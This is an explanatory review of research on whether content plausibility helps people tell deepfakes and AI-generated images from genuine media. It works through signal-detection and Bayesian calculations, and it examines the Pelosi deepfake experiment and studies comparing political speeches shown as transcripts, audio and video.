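# Content plausibility as a cue for detecting synthetic media

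## How plausibility enters the judgement of real or fake

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that an AI system has made or altered. They include deepfakes, which show real people saying or doing things they never said or did, and pictures of people and places that do not exist. A viewer can check whether an item is genuine by tracing its provenance, meaning where it came from and how it reached the viewer, but this takes time and sometimes cannot be completed. It is quicker to judge the item itself, by looking for flaws or asking whether what it shows is likely.

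An artifact is a flaw in rendering, such as waxy skin, a warped edge or lips out of sync with the voice. Semantic plausibility is how likely the depicted content is, given what the viewer knows about the world, regardless of rendering quality.

A viewer may doubt a picture because of an artifact, which is an error in the rendering, or because its content is implausible. In a photograph of a woman ironing a shirt on a crowded commuter train, a thumb that runs into the handle of the iron is an artifact, and it would count against the picture even if she were standing in her own kitchen. A viewer might also wonder what the iron is plugged into and why none of the other passengers is looking. Those doubts concern the content, and better rendering would not remove them. A rough test is whether an oddity would remain if a flawless generator (the AI model that produces a synthetic item) drew the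 same scene again. If it would, it belongs to the content.

### Four kinds of plausibility

The picture of the aunt could be implausible in several ways. It is physically implausible if the steam sinks from the iron to the floor, because that could not happen. It is functionally implausible if the handle sits on the hot plate, because nobody could use such an iron. It is socially implausible if she is ironing on a commuter train, because people do not do that there. It is personally implausible if she has sent her shirts to a laundry for thirty years, although a stranger would see nothing odd in it. For politicians and other public figures, personal plausibility is usually a matter of whether they would say what they appear to say.

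Different kinds of implausibility take different knowledge to notice. Almost anyone can tell that steam shouldn't sink, but a nurse will spot an impossible stethoscope sooner than an accountant will, and judging whether a politician would really say something requires remembering some of what that politician has said before. The same item can therefore seem plausible to one viewer and absurd to another, whereas a sixth finger looks wrong to almost everyone.

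*How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024), a guide for the general public, sorts the signs of an AI-generated picture into five categories: anatomical, stylistic, functional, violations of physics, and sociocultural. The last three match the functional, physical and social kinds fairly well. Examples include a stethoscope with merged earpieces and an embrace in a Japanese workplace, where hugging is uncommon. The guide has no separate category for the personal kind. Its closest advice is to compare the features of a well-known face with other photographs, as with an AI image of Pope Francis whose earlobes have the wrong shape, but this checks the person's appearance rather than their conduct.

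The line between implausible content and artifacts is unclear, especially for physical errors. Some studies count these errors as artifacts, and there is a case for doing so. A shadow that falls towards the lamp is physically impossible, but it is also the kind of mistake a generator makes when rendering an ordinary scene, and a better generator would correct it. Tea that pours upwards, however, is part of the scene being depicted, so better rendering would not remove it. Because researchers draw the line in different places, a finding about "artifacts" in one study may cover errors that another study would count under plausibility.

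Genuine pictures can look implausible too. The guide includes a real photograph of a Ukrainian serviceman with blue tape around his arm. Kamali and colleagues concede that the tape may look suspicious, but Ukrainian forces adopted it to tell their own soldiers from Russian ones. A viewer who does not know this may see a social oddity in an authentic photograph.

### Why content matters more as flaws disappear

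In CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (July 2026), an AI expert said that distorted fingers, unnatural eyes and other obvious flaws had largely disappeared as the technology improved. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* (Emberson and Das, Epoch AI *Data Insights*, December 3, 2026) reports that US adults identify images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For images from models released since 2025, the figure is 54%, and guessing would give 50%. As worded, both rates cover only AI-generated images, so they don't measure how often people mistake real photographs for AI images.

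Other tests give similar results. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, collected about 287,000 judgements from more than 12,500 people around the world, who were right 62% of the time. Participants did best with portraits of people and struggled with natural and urban landscapes. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, used only pictures of men and women but still found an accuracy of 54% among 165 users. Pavão's fakes were harder than average because they came from Midjourney v7, and Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic result. This curation makes the test unrepresentative of what generators produce. Pavão argues that the test may be closer to what people post, because people who share AI portraits also tend to pick the good ones.

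Pavão used the existing text description of each genuine photograph as the prompt for the generator, so that real and fake pictures would show similar scenes, postures and clothes. A typical prompt described a woman standing in front of a restaurant door and smiling. Because such scenes are plausible, the participants had little to go on except appearance, and they scored about four percentage points above chance.

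People do not seem to have adjusted their opinion of their own skill at telling real images from AI-generated ones. Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* showed six of each to 301 US adults in September 2025. 42% felt confident or extremely confident that they could tell the difference, up from 31% in June 2023, although accuracy stayed low.

When appearance is less useful for telling real from fake, content supplies a larger share of the information the viewer has, but this does not make content a better cue than it used to be.

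### What makes a viewer suspicious

The participants in these tests knew that some of the pictures were fake. Outside a test, nobody tells viewers this, and they may never ask whether a picture is real. Timothy R. Levine's *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* offers an explanation, which is that people tend to believe what others communicate. Levine holds that this tendency is adaptive because, as he writes on a web page about the theory, people are honest unless they have a reason not to be. Under the theory, belief is passive, and the listener does not think to doubt until something triggers suspicion.

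Levine's theory grew out of research on human lies. Earlier theories of lie detection focused on nonverbal behaviour that was supposed to reveal emotion or mental effort, whereas Levine emphasises how what a person said compares with what the listener knows of the situation. Detecting synthetic media is loosely similar. Searching a face for signs of nerves resembles searching a picture for artifacts, and asking whether a story fits the facts resembles asking whether a scene is plausible. Implausible content can make a viewer who passively believed a picture start to wonder whether it is real, and can then serve as evidence in that judgement. An experiment that asks "real or AI?" about every picture already makes the viewer wonder, so it can measure only the second effect.

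In Pavão's data, participants took 7.3 seconds per image on average. Quick answers were close to guesses, and accuracy rose with longer viewing. Someone scrolling through a feed spends far less time on most pictures and would look longer only if something prompted them to.

Implausible content does not always prompt people to question it. According to Levine (2022), whether people accept false political information that is implausible and easy to refute is affected by a combination of whether it agrees with their own beliefs, whether it agrees with the views of the people around them, and how often they have met it. A viewer who dislikes a politician may therefore accept a damaging clip without question, while a supporter may find the same clip absurd.

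Plausible content can leave the default in place even when checking would be easy. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026), an essay that applies the theory to AI and misinformation, opens with students who used references that an AI system had made up. An invented reference has an author, a year and a journal, like any other, so nothing about it prompts readers to check it unless they know the literature.

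People trust what they seem to see in pictures and video more than what they only read or hear about, a mental shortcut that media psychologists call the realism heuristic. They would question a written report that someone's aunt irons clothes on trains, but would be more likely to believe a photograph of her doing it. In such a case, the realism heuristic favours believing the image, while the implausible content favours doubting it. Experiments are needed to show which effect is stronger, since neither idea specifies the size of its effect.

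### Sensitivity, response bias and false alarms

A viewer can catch more fakes just by answering "fake" more often. Researchers distinguish this from skill using signal detection theory, which treats each judgement as a decision about noisy evidence. A hit is a fake that the viewer calls fake, and a false alarm is a genuine item that the viewer calls fake. Response bias is a tendency to answer "fake" or "genuine" regardless of the item. Sensitivity is how well the viewer separates fakes from genuine items, independent of that bias.

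The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A judge who guesses has a d′ of 0. Response bias is minus half the sum of the same two terms, and a negative value means the judge leans towards answering "fake".

Two judges can be equally good at telling fakes from genuine items and differ only in bias. Suppose one calls 84% of the fakes and 50% of the genuine items fake, while the other calls 50% of the fakes and 16% of the genuine items fake. Both have a d′ of about 1, and both are right 67% of the time when fakes and genuine items are equally common. Anyone who looked only at the fakes would think the first judge much better because of the higher hit rate.

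A hit rate is hard to interpret on its own, so it helps that Pavão published accuracy for both AI and real images. Participants were right on 51.78% of the AI images and 55.76% of the real ones, so they mistook 44.24% of the real images for AI (the false-alarm rate). These rates give a d′ of about 0.19, with a slight lean towards "real". The calculation is approximate because it treats all participants as a single judge. If the respondents behind the Epoch AI figures were as accurate on photographs as on AI images, their d′ would be about 1.11 for the early images and 0.20 for the recent ones.

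People may call odd items fake more readily than ordinary ones. This raises their sensitivity, or ability to tell fake from real, if odd content is much more common among fakes. But if odd content is equally common among genuine items, the cue produces hits and false alarms at the same rate. People then become more suspicious of odd items without getting better at detecting fakes, even if they feel that they have improved.

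A news outlet can also be harmed when readers mistake its genuine photographs for fakes. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,870 UK adults in which the same news article appeared with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many participants thought the real photograph was AI-made. Those who thought their image was AI-made showed about 10 percentage points less demand for the outlet's newsletter and rated the outlet's quality lower by a similar amount, even when the photograph was authentic. The researchers assigned the images but not the beliefs, so part of the gap may come from readers who already had a low opinion of the outlet.

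### The reasons people give and the cues that move them

People can usually say why a picture looked fake, but the reason they give may not be what changed their judgement. Someone who sees a picture of their aunt ironing may doubt it at once because she never irons, then search for a flaw, find a soft edge on her thumb, and give that as the reason. The reverse can also happen, when a vague feeling that the light is wrong leads a viewer to look for a fault in the story.

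Memory also makes it difficult to rely on people's remarks about their own reasoning. Adena and colleagues found that participants were poor at recalling where the photograph had come from, even though they had seen it in the same study, and recalling one's own reasoning is more demanding.

To find out which cues change people's answers, an experimenter has to vary the content while keeping the rendering fixed, or the reverse, and show the versions to different people at random. If the share of "fake" answers changes, the altered feature caused the change, whatever participants write in the comment box. Comments are still useful because they show what people notice without prompting in pictures that were not designed for an experiment, but they cannot show how much each observation affected the answer. Experiments can measure this, but only for the features that the experimenter chose to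 vary.

Viewers could rely heavily on plausibility, and honestly say so, but this reliance would be mistaken if genuine recordings were implausible as often as fakes. Checking this requires counting how often implausible content appears in each.

### Combining appearance and content

The count leads to a number, the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a cue appears in fakes than in genuine items. A ratio of 4 means that the cue is four times as common among fakes. A ratio of 1 means that it carries no information, and a ratio below 1 counts in favour of the item. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form if one works with odds:

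odds of fake = prior odds × likelihood ratio of appearance × likelihood ratio of content

The prior odds are the odds before anyone has looked at the item. If fakes and genuine items are equally common, the prior odds are 1. The probability equals the odds divided by the odds plus one, so odds of 4 give a probability of 4/5, or 80%.

The following example is invented, except for the two rates from Epoch AI. It concerns an item that looks fake to the viewer, and it assumes even prior odds and equal accuracy on real and fake items. Among early images, fakes look fake 71% of the time and genuine items 29% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.71/0.29, or 2.45. For recent images the ratio is 0.54/0.46, or 1.17. Equal accuracy is not far off for recent images, because Pavão's separate rates for fake and real pictures, 51.78% and 44.24%, also give 1.17, but it remains an assumption for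 early ones.

Suppose that 40% of fakes and 10% of genuine items have implausible content. An implausible item then has a content ratio of 0.40/0.10, or 4. A plausible one has a ratio of 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67, which is weak evidence that it is genuine.

| Item that looks fake | Appearance ratio | Content ratio | Probability of fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early image, implausible content | 2.45 | 4 | 91% |
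| Early image, plausible content | 2.45 | 0.67 | 62% |
| Recent image, implausible content | 1.17 | 4 | 82% |
| Recent image, plausible content | 1.17 | 0.67 | 44% |
| Recent image, after forgers cut their implausible share to 10% | 1.17 | 1 | 54% |

Of 1,000 recent fakes, 540 look fake, and 216 of those also have implausible content. Of 1,000 genuine items, 460 look fake, and 46 of those also have implausible content. In total, 262 items look fake and have implausible content, and 216 of them, or 82%, are fakes.

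Implausible content raises the probability that an early image is fake from 71% to 91%, and that a recent one is fake from 54% to 82%. The content ratio is 4 in both cases. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied ratios become sums, content supplies about 61% of the evidence against the early image and about 90% of the evidence against the recent one, so a viewer who ignores content has little other evidence to use when judging recent images.

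In the last row, forgers reduce the share of implausible items to 10%, the same as among genuine items. The content ratio then falls to 1 and the probability returns to 54%, the same as from appearance alone. Forgers can do this just by choosing more plausible subjects, without making their fakes look any better. Viewers who still trust the cue would reject the 10% of genuine items that are implausible, without getting any better at telling real from fake.

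Even prior odds are also a high estimate of how common fakes are. If only one item in ten is fake, the prior odds are 1/9, and a recent image that both looks fake and shows something implausible has a 34% probability of being fake, so about two out of three such items would be genuine. Viewers seldom know how common fakes are in a given feed or inbox, so they have to guess the prior odds, which are the most important number in the calculation.

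Finally, the rule in this form assumes that the two cues are independent among fakes and, separately, among genuine items, so that within each group an implausible scene is no more likely to look fake than a plausible one. This may not hold, because a viewer who finds the content hard to believe may examine the picture more closely and be readier to see a flaw, and an unusual scene may be harder for a generator to render. In the extreme case, every implausible item looks fake to the viewer. "Looks fake" then adds nothing once the content is known to be implausible, and the correct odds are 4, or 80%, for early and recent images alike. The formula would give 91% for the early ones because it counts the same evidence twice. Real viewers presumably fall between this extreme and full independence, and an experiment with deepfakes of the American politician Nancy Pelosi gives evidence that the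 two cues are related.

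## The Pelosi deepfakes: one setting, more and less plausible statements

In July 2022, 601 American adults each watched a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, giving a speech. *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* (Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, 2025) describes the experiment. Most participants saw one of three deepfakes, which a visual effects specialist had made for the study from the same genuine footage. The deepfakes had the same background, length and tone of voice, and differed only in what Pelosi said. In one, Pelosi, a Democrat, called on Democrats and Republicans to come closer together, much as she had in real speeches over the years. In another she attacked her own party, and in the third she praised the Republicans. The control group saw an authentic video of her.

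The experiment concerns personal plausibility. Some politicians often praise the other side, but Pelosi was famous enough that most American adults had some idea of what she stood for and would find such praise strange coming from her.

### Why nobody asked whether the video was real

After the video, the researchers asked participants to write a few sentences about their general thoughts on it. They avoided words such as "credible" and "trustworthy" because, in terms of truth-default theory, a question about credibility could itself have triggered suspicion, and they wanted to know whether Pelosi's words would be enough to trigger it.

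Because the question was open, coders had to interpret the answers. They sorted people into four groups: those who accepted the video as authentic, those who doubted it, those who were sure it was fake, and those whose comments did not settle the matter, for instance because they only insulted Pelosi. When two coders sorted the same tenth of the material, they agreed on 95% of it. The "accepted" group is broad, though, because it includes viewers who simply discussed the speech as if Pelosi had given it, many of whom may never have wondered whether she had. Their acceptance is weaker than the answer "real" in a test like Pavão's, where everyone knew that some of the pictures were fake.

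### How many viewers doubted each version

| Response | Call for unity | Attack on Democrats or praise of Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the video as authentic | 69.6% | 38.5% |
| Doubted it | 7.4% | 18.7% |
| Were sure it was fake | 3.7% | 20.5% |
| Did not settle the matter (the remainder) | 19.3% | 22.3% |

The implausible speeches raised the share of viewers who doubted or rejected the video from 11.1% to 39.2%. Hameleers and colleagues report an odds ratio of 5.13, meaning the odds of doubt were about five times as high for an implausible speech as for the call for unity. The percentages in the table give nearly the same ratio, 5.2 (39.2/60.8 divided by 11.1/88.9), so the published figure groups viewers who doubted the video with those who rejected it, and compares them with everyone else who saw the same version.

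The 95% confidence interval around that ratio, from 3.45 to 7.63, looks too narrow. The percentages for the call for unity exactly match a group of 135 viewers in which 94 accepted the video, 10 doubted it and 5 rejected it. With only 15 people doubting or rejecting the video, an interval from roughly 3 to 9 would be more realistic. The effect is large even at the bottom of that range.

Viewers responded in much the same way whether the deepfake showed Pelosi attacking Democrats or praising Republicans. If they had only been reacting to an unpleasant tone, the attack should have raised more suspicion than the praise.

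The researchers conclude that it is inaccurate to think deepfakes can make anyone say anything, because viewers judge the words against what they know about the speaker. That seems right up to a point, but 38.5% of viewers accepted a speech that the researchers had designed to be out of character, about as many as doubted or rejected it. One of those who accepted it called it a "very strong statement". Some may not have been listening closely. At the end of the survey, about a quarter of the people who had seen a deepfake could not identify its message, and a viewer who missed the message could not have found it odd. The effect of plausibility was probably larger among attentive viewers than the table suggests.

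### The reasons viewers gave

Coders also recorded why people were suspicious. Participants cited a conflict with Pelosi's known views in 5.8% of cases for the call for unity and 47.1% for the implausible speeches. One wrote, "I don't believe for a second that she would say something like this." Remarks that the video seemed artificial or manipulated also rose, from 15.6% to 41.8%, while complaints that Pelosi was insincere fell from 40.0% to 29.6%.

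It is unclear what these are percentages of. In the text of the paper they are shares of everyone exposed to a given version, but the heading of the table summarising the reasons mentions only participants who expressed doubt. If 40.0% of all viewers thought Pelosi insincere, that was by far the most common objection to the call for unity, whereas 40.0% of 15 doubters would be six people.

The percentages fit a base of all 135 viewers better than a base of 15. In a group of 15, each person is 6.7% of the total, so no whole number of people gives 5.8% or 15.6%. Out of 135, 54 people are 40.0%, 21 are 15.6% and 8 are 5.9%, only a tenth of a point from 5.8%. For the implausible speeches, the three reasons add up to 118.5%, so some viewers must have given more than one.

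If these percentages are shares of all viewers, more people mentioned a conflict with Pelosi's views (47.1%) or an artificial look (41.8%) than doubted or rejected the video (39.2%). In that case, some people who noticed something odd must have neither doubted nor rejected it. Hameleers and colleagues describe viewers who thought the speech did not match Pelosi's beliefs but still took the recording to be authentic.

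### Doubting Pelosi instead of the recording

Most people who were uneasy about the call for unity doubted Pelosi's sincerity. They thought she was acting or reading a script that someone else had written. One of them wrote, "She looked a little weird, like she was saying this under duress". Their unease was partly justified, since Pelosi never gave the speech, but they already had an explanation other than AI for a politician sounding insincere.

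Insincerity is a less convincing explanation when a Democratic leader attacks Democrats. People are usually insincere for a reason, and it is hard to see what she would gain. About three in ten viewers of the implausible speeches still thought of insincerity, but many more now talked about manipulation.

So viewers of every version may have noticed the same stiffness in the face or flatness in the voice, and the words may only have affected how they explained it. They might attribute a stiff delivery to a politician reading a script if the speech was believable, and to software if it wasn't. The experiment did not test this, but it would fit the finding that participants rated the versions as similar in quality. Suspicious viewers may also have looked harder and found more flaws, or mentioned the lips only to justify a doubt that the words had raised.

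### Why the two cues are not independent

All of these explanations are hard to reconcile with the simple version of Bayes' rule, which treats appearance and content as independent among fakes and among genuine items. These Pelosi clips are all fakes and share the same footage, yet viewers were 2.7 times as likely to say the video seemed manipulated when the words were implausible.

How much a viewer should discount an artificial look depends on how often genuine recordings of surprising statements also look artificial. The experiment included no such recordings, so the percentages for them here are hypothetical. Suppose Pelosi really had praised the Republicans on camera and 10% of viewers thought the recording looked manipulated. The likelihood ratio would be about 4, given the 41.8% for the deepfakes, and an artificial look would remain good evidence of manipulation even when the words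 were surprising. If 30% of viewers had thought so, the ratio would be only 1.4.

The 41.8% includes people who asserted that the video was fake without naming a flaw, so it is not a count of artifacts. The researchers' example for this category is a participant who insisted that the video was not a true recording of Pelosi and so "must be a deep fake". Others were more specific and mentioned lips that did not match the words. Some of those who named no flaw may have been judging the content. Implausible words clearly led to more talk of manipulation, but it is less clear whether people actually saw more flaws.

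### Could the implausible clips have been worse fakes?

The clips use the same footage, but each speech needed its own lip movements and audio, and these may have been rendered better in the call for unity than in the other two speeches. If so, viewers were responding partly to differences in quality between the clips.

Participants rated the videos as similar in quality, which counts against this explanation. So does the fact that the attack on Democrats and the praise of Republicans drew similar responses, even though their lip movements and audio also differed. If rendering quality had varied by chance from script to script, responses to these two would probably have differed as well. But with only three clips, one lucky result in the call for unity could produce the same pattern. Outsiders cannot check, because the researchers have published the scripts but kept the deepfakes private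 to prevent their spread. A simple test would be to show the clips to people who do not understand English, since they could judge the lips and voice without being influenced by the message.

Other experiments share this problem. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 studies of how deepfakes affect viewers, published up to April 2024. They found none that explored how resolution, clarity of sound or artifacts influence what people think of a deepfake. Only four of the 20 experiments in the review reported checking how credible the deepfakes were as a measure of their quality.

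Some indirect evidence suggests that rendering matters. In *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, Hameleers compared deepfakes with cheapfakes, which are videos altered by simpler means than AI. Both carried a similar message against immigration, and participants found the deepfakes less credible. This is not a clean comparison either, because the two kinds of video appeared in separate experiments, but the difference is hard to explain by the message alone.

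### Party loyalty and the wish to be accurate

Hameleers and colleagues found no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats, either in how readily they called a video fake or in how well they separated the deepfakes from the authentic video, although the two parties might be expected to disagree about what Pelosi would say. In the paper's discussion, Hameleers and colleagues describe the parties as equally likely to accept or reject deepfakes, but the estimates are too imprecise to support that. The odds ratio between the parties could lie anywhere from about 0.6 to about 14, so the study may have missed a large partisan difference.

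Still, the difference might be small in this case because people who love Pelosi and people who loathe her would agree that she does not usually praise Republicans. The participant who did not believe it "for a second" said that Pelosi had no respect for Donald Trump or the country and cared only about money. This hostile opinion led to the correct answer. The researchers counted 36.2% of responses as driven by a wish to be accurate and only 4.1% as driven by dislike of Pelosi, but these motives are hard to separate because a viewer's dislike can be part of what they think they know about her.

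Party did make a difference in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), where Republicans found the statements in deepfakes of Joe Biden more believable than Democrats or independents did. When supporters and opponents see a politician differently, the same invented sentence can seem in character to only one group. The Pelosi scripts went against a trait that both sides knew about, which may be why they did not divide people much.

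Participants who were more motivated to be accurate were no better at telling deepfakes from the authentic video either. They rated themselves on four statements, such as whether they look for information that corrects their misconceptions. Those with higher scores were slightly less likely to call a video a deepfake, but this effect was barely statistically significant (p = .049). The results were the same for a questionnaire about need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking hard.

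This seems to clash with another experiment by the same team, reported in *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), which had 1,187 participants in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants who did better on a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people think past a tempting but wrong answer, gave deepfakes lower credibility ratings. But doing well on this test is different from saying that one cares about the truth. Lower ratings also don't prove better judgement, because a person who distrusts everything would give them too.

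That larger experiment supports the main result, since a deepfake with plausible content again seemed substantially more credible than ones with implausible content. But it also featured a prominent Democrat and came from the same laboratory, so it is not an independent replication.

### The earlier Dutch experiment

The idea that viewers compare a speech with what they know of the speaker came from a Dutch study by the same three researchers, *They would never say anything like this! Reasons to doubt political deepfakes* (2024). Its 829 participants received a politician's speech as text or video, either authentic or altered by the researchers to include a radical right-wing populist message. Participants struggled to tell the deepfake from the related authentic video. When they doubted the deepfake, it was more likely because its content was far from reality than because of a technical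 glitch.

The Dutch experiment used only one forged message, so it could not show whether a milder one would have raised less suspicion. The Pelosi experiment was designed to answer that question and succeeded.

The same reason was more common in both experiments, but the gap is modest in the American data. Among viewers of the implausible Pelosi speeches, 47.1% mentioned the conflict with her views and 41.8% mentioned manipulation. Many people gave both reasons, and the manipulation category includes bare claims that the video was fake, so the order shouldn't be given much weight. Concluding from either experiment that viewers care about content and ignore rendering would be risky.

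### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment tested only Pelosi, an unusually familiar politician with consistent positions. Viewers know much less about a local councillor or a foreign minister, and would presumably find it harder to tell when a statement is out of character. The speeches were also either quite plausible or very implausible, so the experiment cannot show how implausible a statement can be before viewers begin to object. The deepfakes also date from 2022. Better rendering would leave viewers fewer real flaws to point to, and perhaps less reason to talk about manipulation, but the conflict with Pelosi's views would be just as visible.

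A more serious gap is that there was only one authentic video. The paper gives no acceptance rate for it, only an odds ratio showing that viewers were far less likely to classify a deepfake as authentic than the real video. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough idea of how often people volunteer suspicions about genuine political videos. Participants answered a similarly open question about clips of Donald Trump and Joe Biden, and coders found suspicion in 6% of responses to the real videos. The 11.1% for Pelosi's call for unity is not far above that, although the politicians and the coding were different.

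A figure for ordinary genuine videos does not measure how viewers judge a genuine recording of a politician saying something unexpected. Without such a recording for comparison, the rise from 11.1% to 39.2% shows only that implausible words make people more suspicious of fakes. If implausible words make people equally suspicious of genuine speeches, they do not help viewers tell the two apart.

WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes a worrying example from an experiment with an authentic clip in which Trump, then president, urged Americans to take precautions against COVID-19. The clip was believed to be real by 81% of Republicans but only 58% of Democrats. Many Democrats presumably thought Trump would never say such a thing, although disliking a clip that flattered him could have had the same effect.

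Everyone in the Pelosi experiment received the words together with a face and a voice, so the results cannot show how well viewers could judge the speech from its words and their knowledge of the speaker alone.

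## Political speeches shown as text, audio and video

A transcript has no face or voice, so readers can judge it only by its words and what they know of the speaker. Groh and colleagues ran five experiments between 2021 and 2023, with 2,215 recruited participants, and three compared transcripts with other formats. They showed the same speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden as text, sound, silent video and combinations of these, and measured how often people told genuine speeches from fabricated ones.

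### Genuine and invented speeches

The main set has 32 clips averaging 21 seconds. Half are genuine, and half are deepfakes in which the president's lips move to an invented speech. Groh and colleagues took the invented words from political pundits and fact-checking sources, choosing statements that sounded like the president but misrepresented his positions. Some present a view he once held as his current one, and others attribute someone else's words to him. The topics include gun control, social security and school reform.

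The set is balanced between speeches that fit the president's known views and speeches that do not. To check this, the researchers asked 84 people how well each transcript matched those views. Participants rated the in-character speeches as a better match on average, but by less than half a standard deviation, so many of the out-of-character speeches were probably only mildly surprising.

In the first experiment, in March and April 2021, 501 Americans judged up to 32 speeches each. Each speech appeared randomly as a transcript, audio, silent video or video with sound, and the last three came with or without subtitles. Voice actors imitated the presidents for the deepfakes. Participants knew that half the speeches were fake, and they learned the right answer after each one.

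In June 2023 the researchers repeated the comparison with 1,006 Americans, using better lip movements and voices cloned with a commercial text-to-speech product. This time participants did not know how many speeches were fake and got no feedback until the end.

| Format | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2023 | Fakes called fake, 2023 | Genuine speeches called fake, 2023 | d′, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
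| Transcript | 57% | 58% | 52% | 38% | 0.38 |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% | 61% | 37% | 0.62 |
| Audio | 81% | 65% | 64% | 34% | 0.78 |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% | 74% | 25% | 1.32 |

The last three columns are approximate because they come from averaging the published accuracy for each speech and treating all participants as a single judge.

In 2021, participants were 24 percentage points more accurate with audio than with transcripts, and 29 points more accurate with video with sound. In 2023, these gains were 7 and 16 points. The fabricated speeches had the same wording in both years, and accuracy on transcripts hardly changed. The fall in accuracy for audio and video may be partly due to the lack of feedback, but the cloned voices clearly mattered. In a separate experiment with 302 people, participants identified 83% of the deepfake videos with an actor's voice and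 72% of those with a cloned voice.

Another 41,313 people took the 2021 test online without being recruited. They scored 83% on video with sound but only 43% on transcripts, worse than guessing. Most lived outside the United States and may have known less about the two presidents. It is unclear whether the words misled them, though, because an earlier analysis that weighted answers by confidence gave part of this group 53% on transcripts.

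### What accuracy on transcripts measures

Accuracy on transcripts shows how well people can detect fakes from content alone, and in these experiments it was low. Readers in the 2023 experiment called 52% of the fakes and 38% of the genuine speeches fake, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Even this ratio may overstate the value of plausibility, since some readers may have remembered hearing a genuine speech.

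The mix of speeches in the set also limits how much plausibility could help. If out-of-character speeches are as common among the genuine clips as among the fakes, a clash with the president's views has a likelihood ratio of 1, and readers must rely on finer points such as phrasing. Readers could do better than 58% where forgers often make politicians say outlandish things. The 58% figure applies to these 32 speeches and could differ for others.

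In 2023, about two thirds of readers judged two real Biden transcripts to be fake, and 38% and 48% of viewers still called the same speeches fake when shown them as video with sound. In the experiment with 302 people, the genuine video most often mistaken for a fake showed Barack Obama talking to the Russian politician Dmitry Medvedev near a microphone they did not know was on. The most convincing deepfake showed Trump describing his phenomenal respect for women in a cloned voice.

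### Speeches that did not fit the speaker

An early version of the paper, *Human Detection of Political Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and Picard, 2022), analyses the out-of-character speeches separately, but the published version does not. The early version compares silent videos with and without subtitles. Both show the same face, so the subtitles add only the words.

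Subtitles raised confidence-weighted accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, but Groh and colleagues report that it was 5.0 points lower with subtitles for out-of-character speeches. This drop came from the genuine clips, for which it fell by 6.8 points, while there was no significant change for the fabricated ones.

These losses may be smaller than they sound. They appear to be regression interaction terms, which measure the difference between the effect of subtitles on out-of-character speeches and their effect on the rest. If so, the gain of 4.7 and the loss of 5.0 roughly cancel, and subtitles made little difference when the words were out of character.

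Unlike the Pelosi experiment, this one included genuine recordings of politicians saying unexpected things. The unexpected words made those recordings harder to recognise as genuine but did not make the fakes significantly easier to catch. The evidence is modest, since the effect on genuine clips was only moderately significant (p = .021) and rests on a few speeches. Accuracy on genuine clips fell by 17.5 points among participants who got every question on the cognitive reflection test wrong, but the drop disappeared among those who got all three right.

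### Relying on a cue and gaining from it

Groh and colleagues conclude that people rely more on how something is said than on what is said. Their results support this if "rely" means that audio and video improved accuracy more than the words did.

However, accuracy does not measure how much weight people give to a cue. Someone who relies entirely on content and rejects every out-of-character speech would score 50% on a balanced set. The effect of subtitles suggests that words influenced people's answers, even where they did not make those answers more accurate. The conclusion is therefore compatible with Hameleers and colleagues' finding that implausible statements made viewers of the Pelosi deepfakes much more suspicious.

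The experiments count against a simple version of the realism heuristic, which predicts that people trust video more than text. In the 2021 data, participants called transcripts fake in 37% of trials, compared with 48% for silent videos without subtitles and 52% to 54% for the other formats. Transcripts have no visible flaws, and many readers apparently accepted them as real when unsure.

Some researchers have found no difference between formats. WashU reports that deepfake videos convinced over 40% of a representative American sample that made-up scandals had happened, about the same share as text or audio with equivalent content. This measures how many people a fake persuades, whereas Groh and colleagues measured how well people separate fakes from genuine speeches. The same researchers behind the WashU result also compared formats on that second measure and found no difference, but they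 used only six deepfakes and nine genuine videos, some of them satirical.

### Viewers who are not looking for fakes

In December 2023, Groh and colleagues asked 200 people what came to mind after each speech, without mentioning authenticity. Fabricated transcripts rarely raised suspicion, which participants voiced in 7.3% of responses to them and 4.8% of responses to genuine transcripts. For video with sound, the figures were 32.4% for deepfakes and 6% for genuine videos. Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on each item and write at least 50 characters, so they were probably more attentive than someone scrolling through a feed.

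A better deepfake raised no extra suspicion. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed 1,093 people in the UK five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. In one group, which saw only genuine videos, 34.1% of participants said they had noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 32.9% in another group, where a visual effects artist's deepfake replaced one of the videos.

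The deepfake had neutral content, with no strange words or obvious flaws to alert viewers. That may explain the contrast with the political speeches, but with only one deepfake, it is hard to separate the effect of its quality from that of its content. The question also came after all five videos, when some viewers may have forgotten a passing doubt.

A third group learned in advance that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% selected just the deepfake, while 45% selected more than one video and so wrongly flagged at least one genuine one. This is a demanding test, since a viewer who is right about each video 65% of the time would get all five right only 12% of the time. Among those who selected just one video, 39.3% chose correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

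### Newer faces and voices

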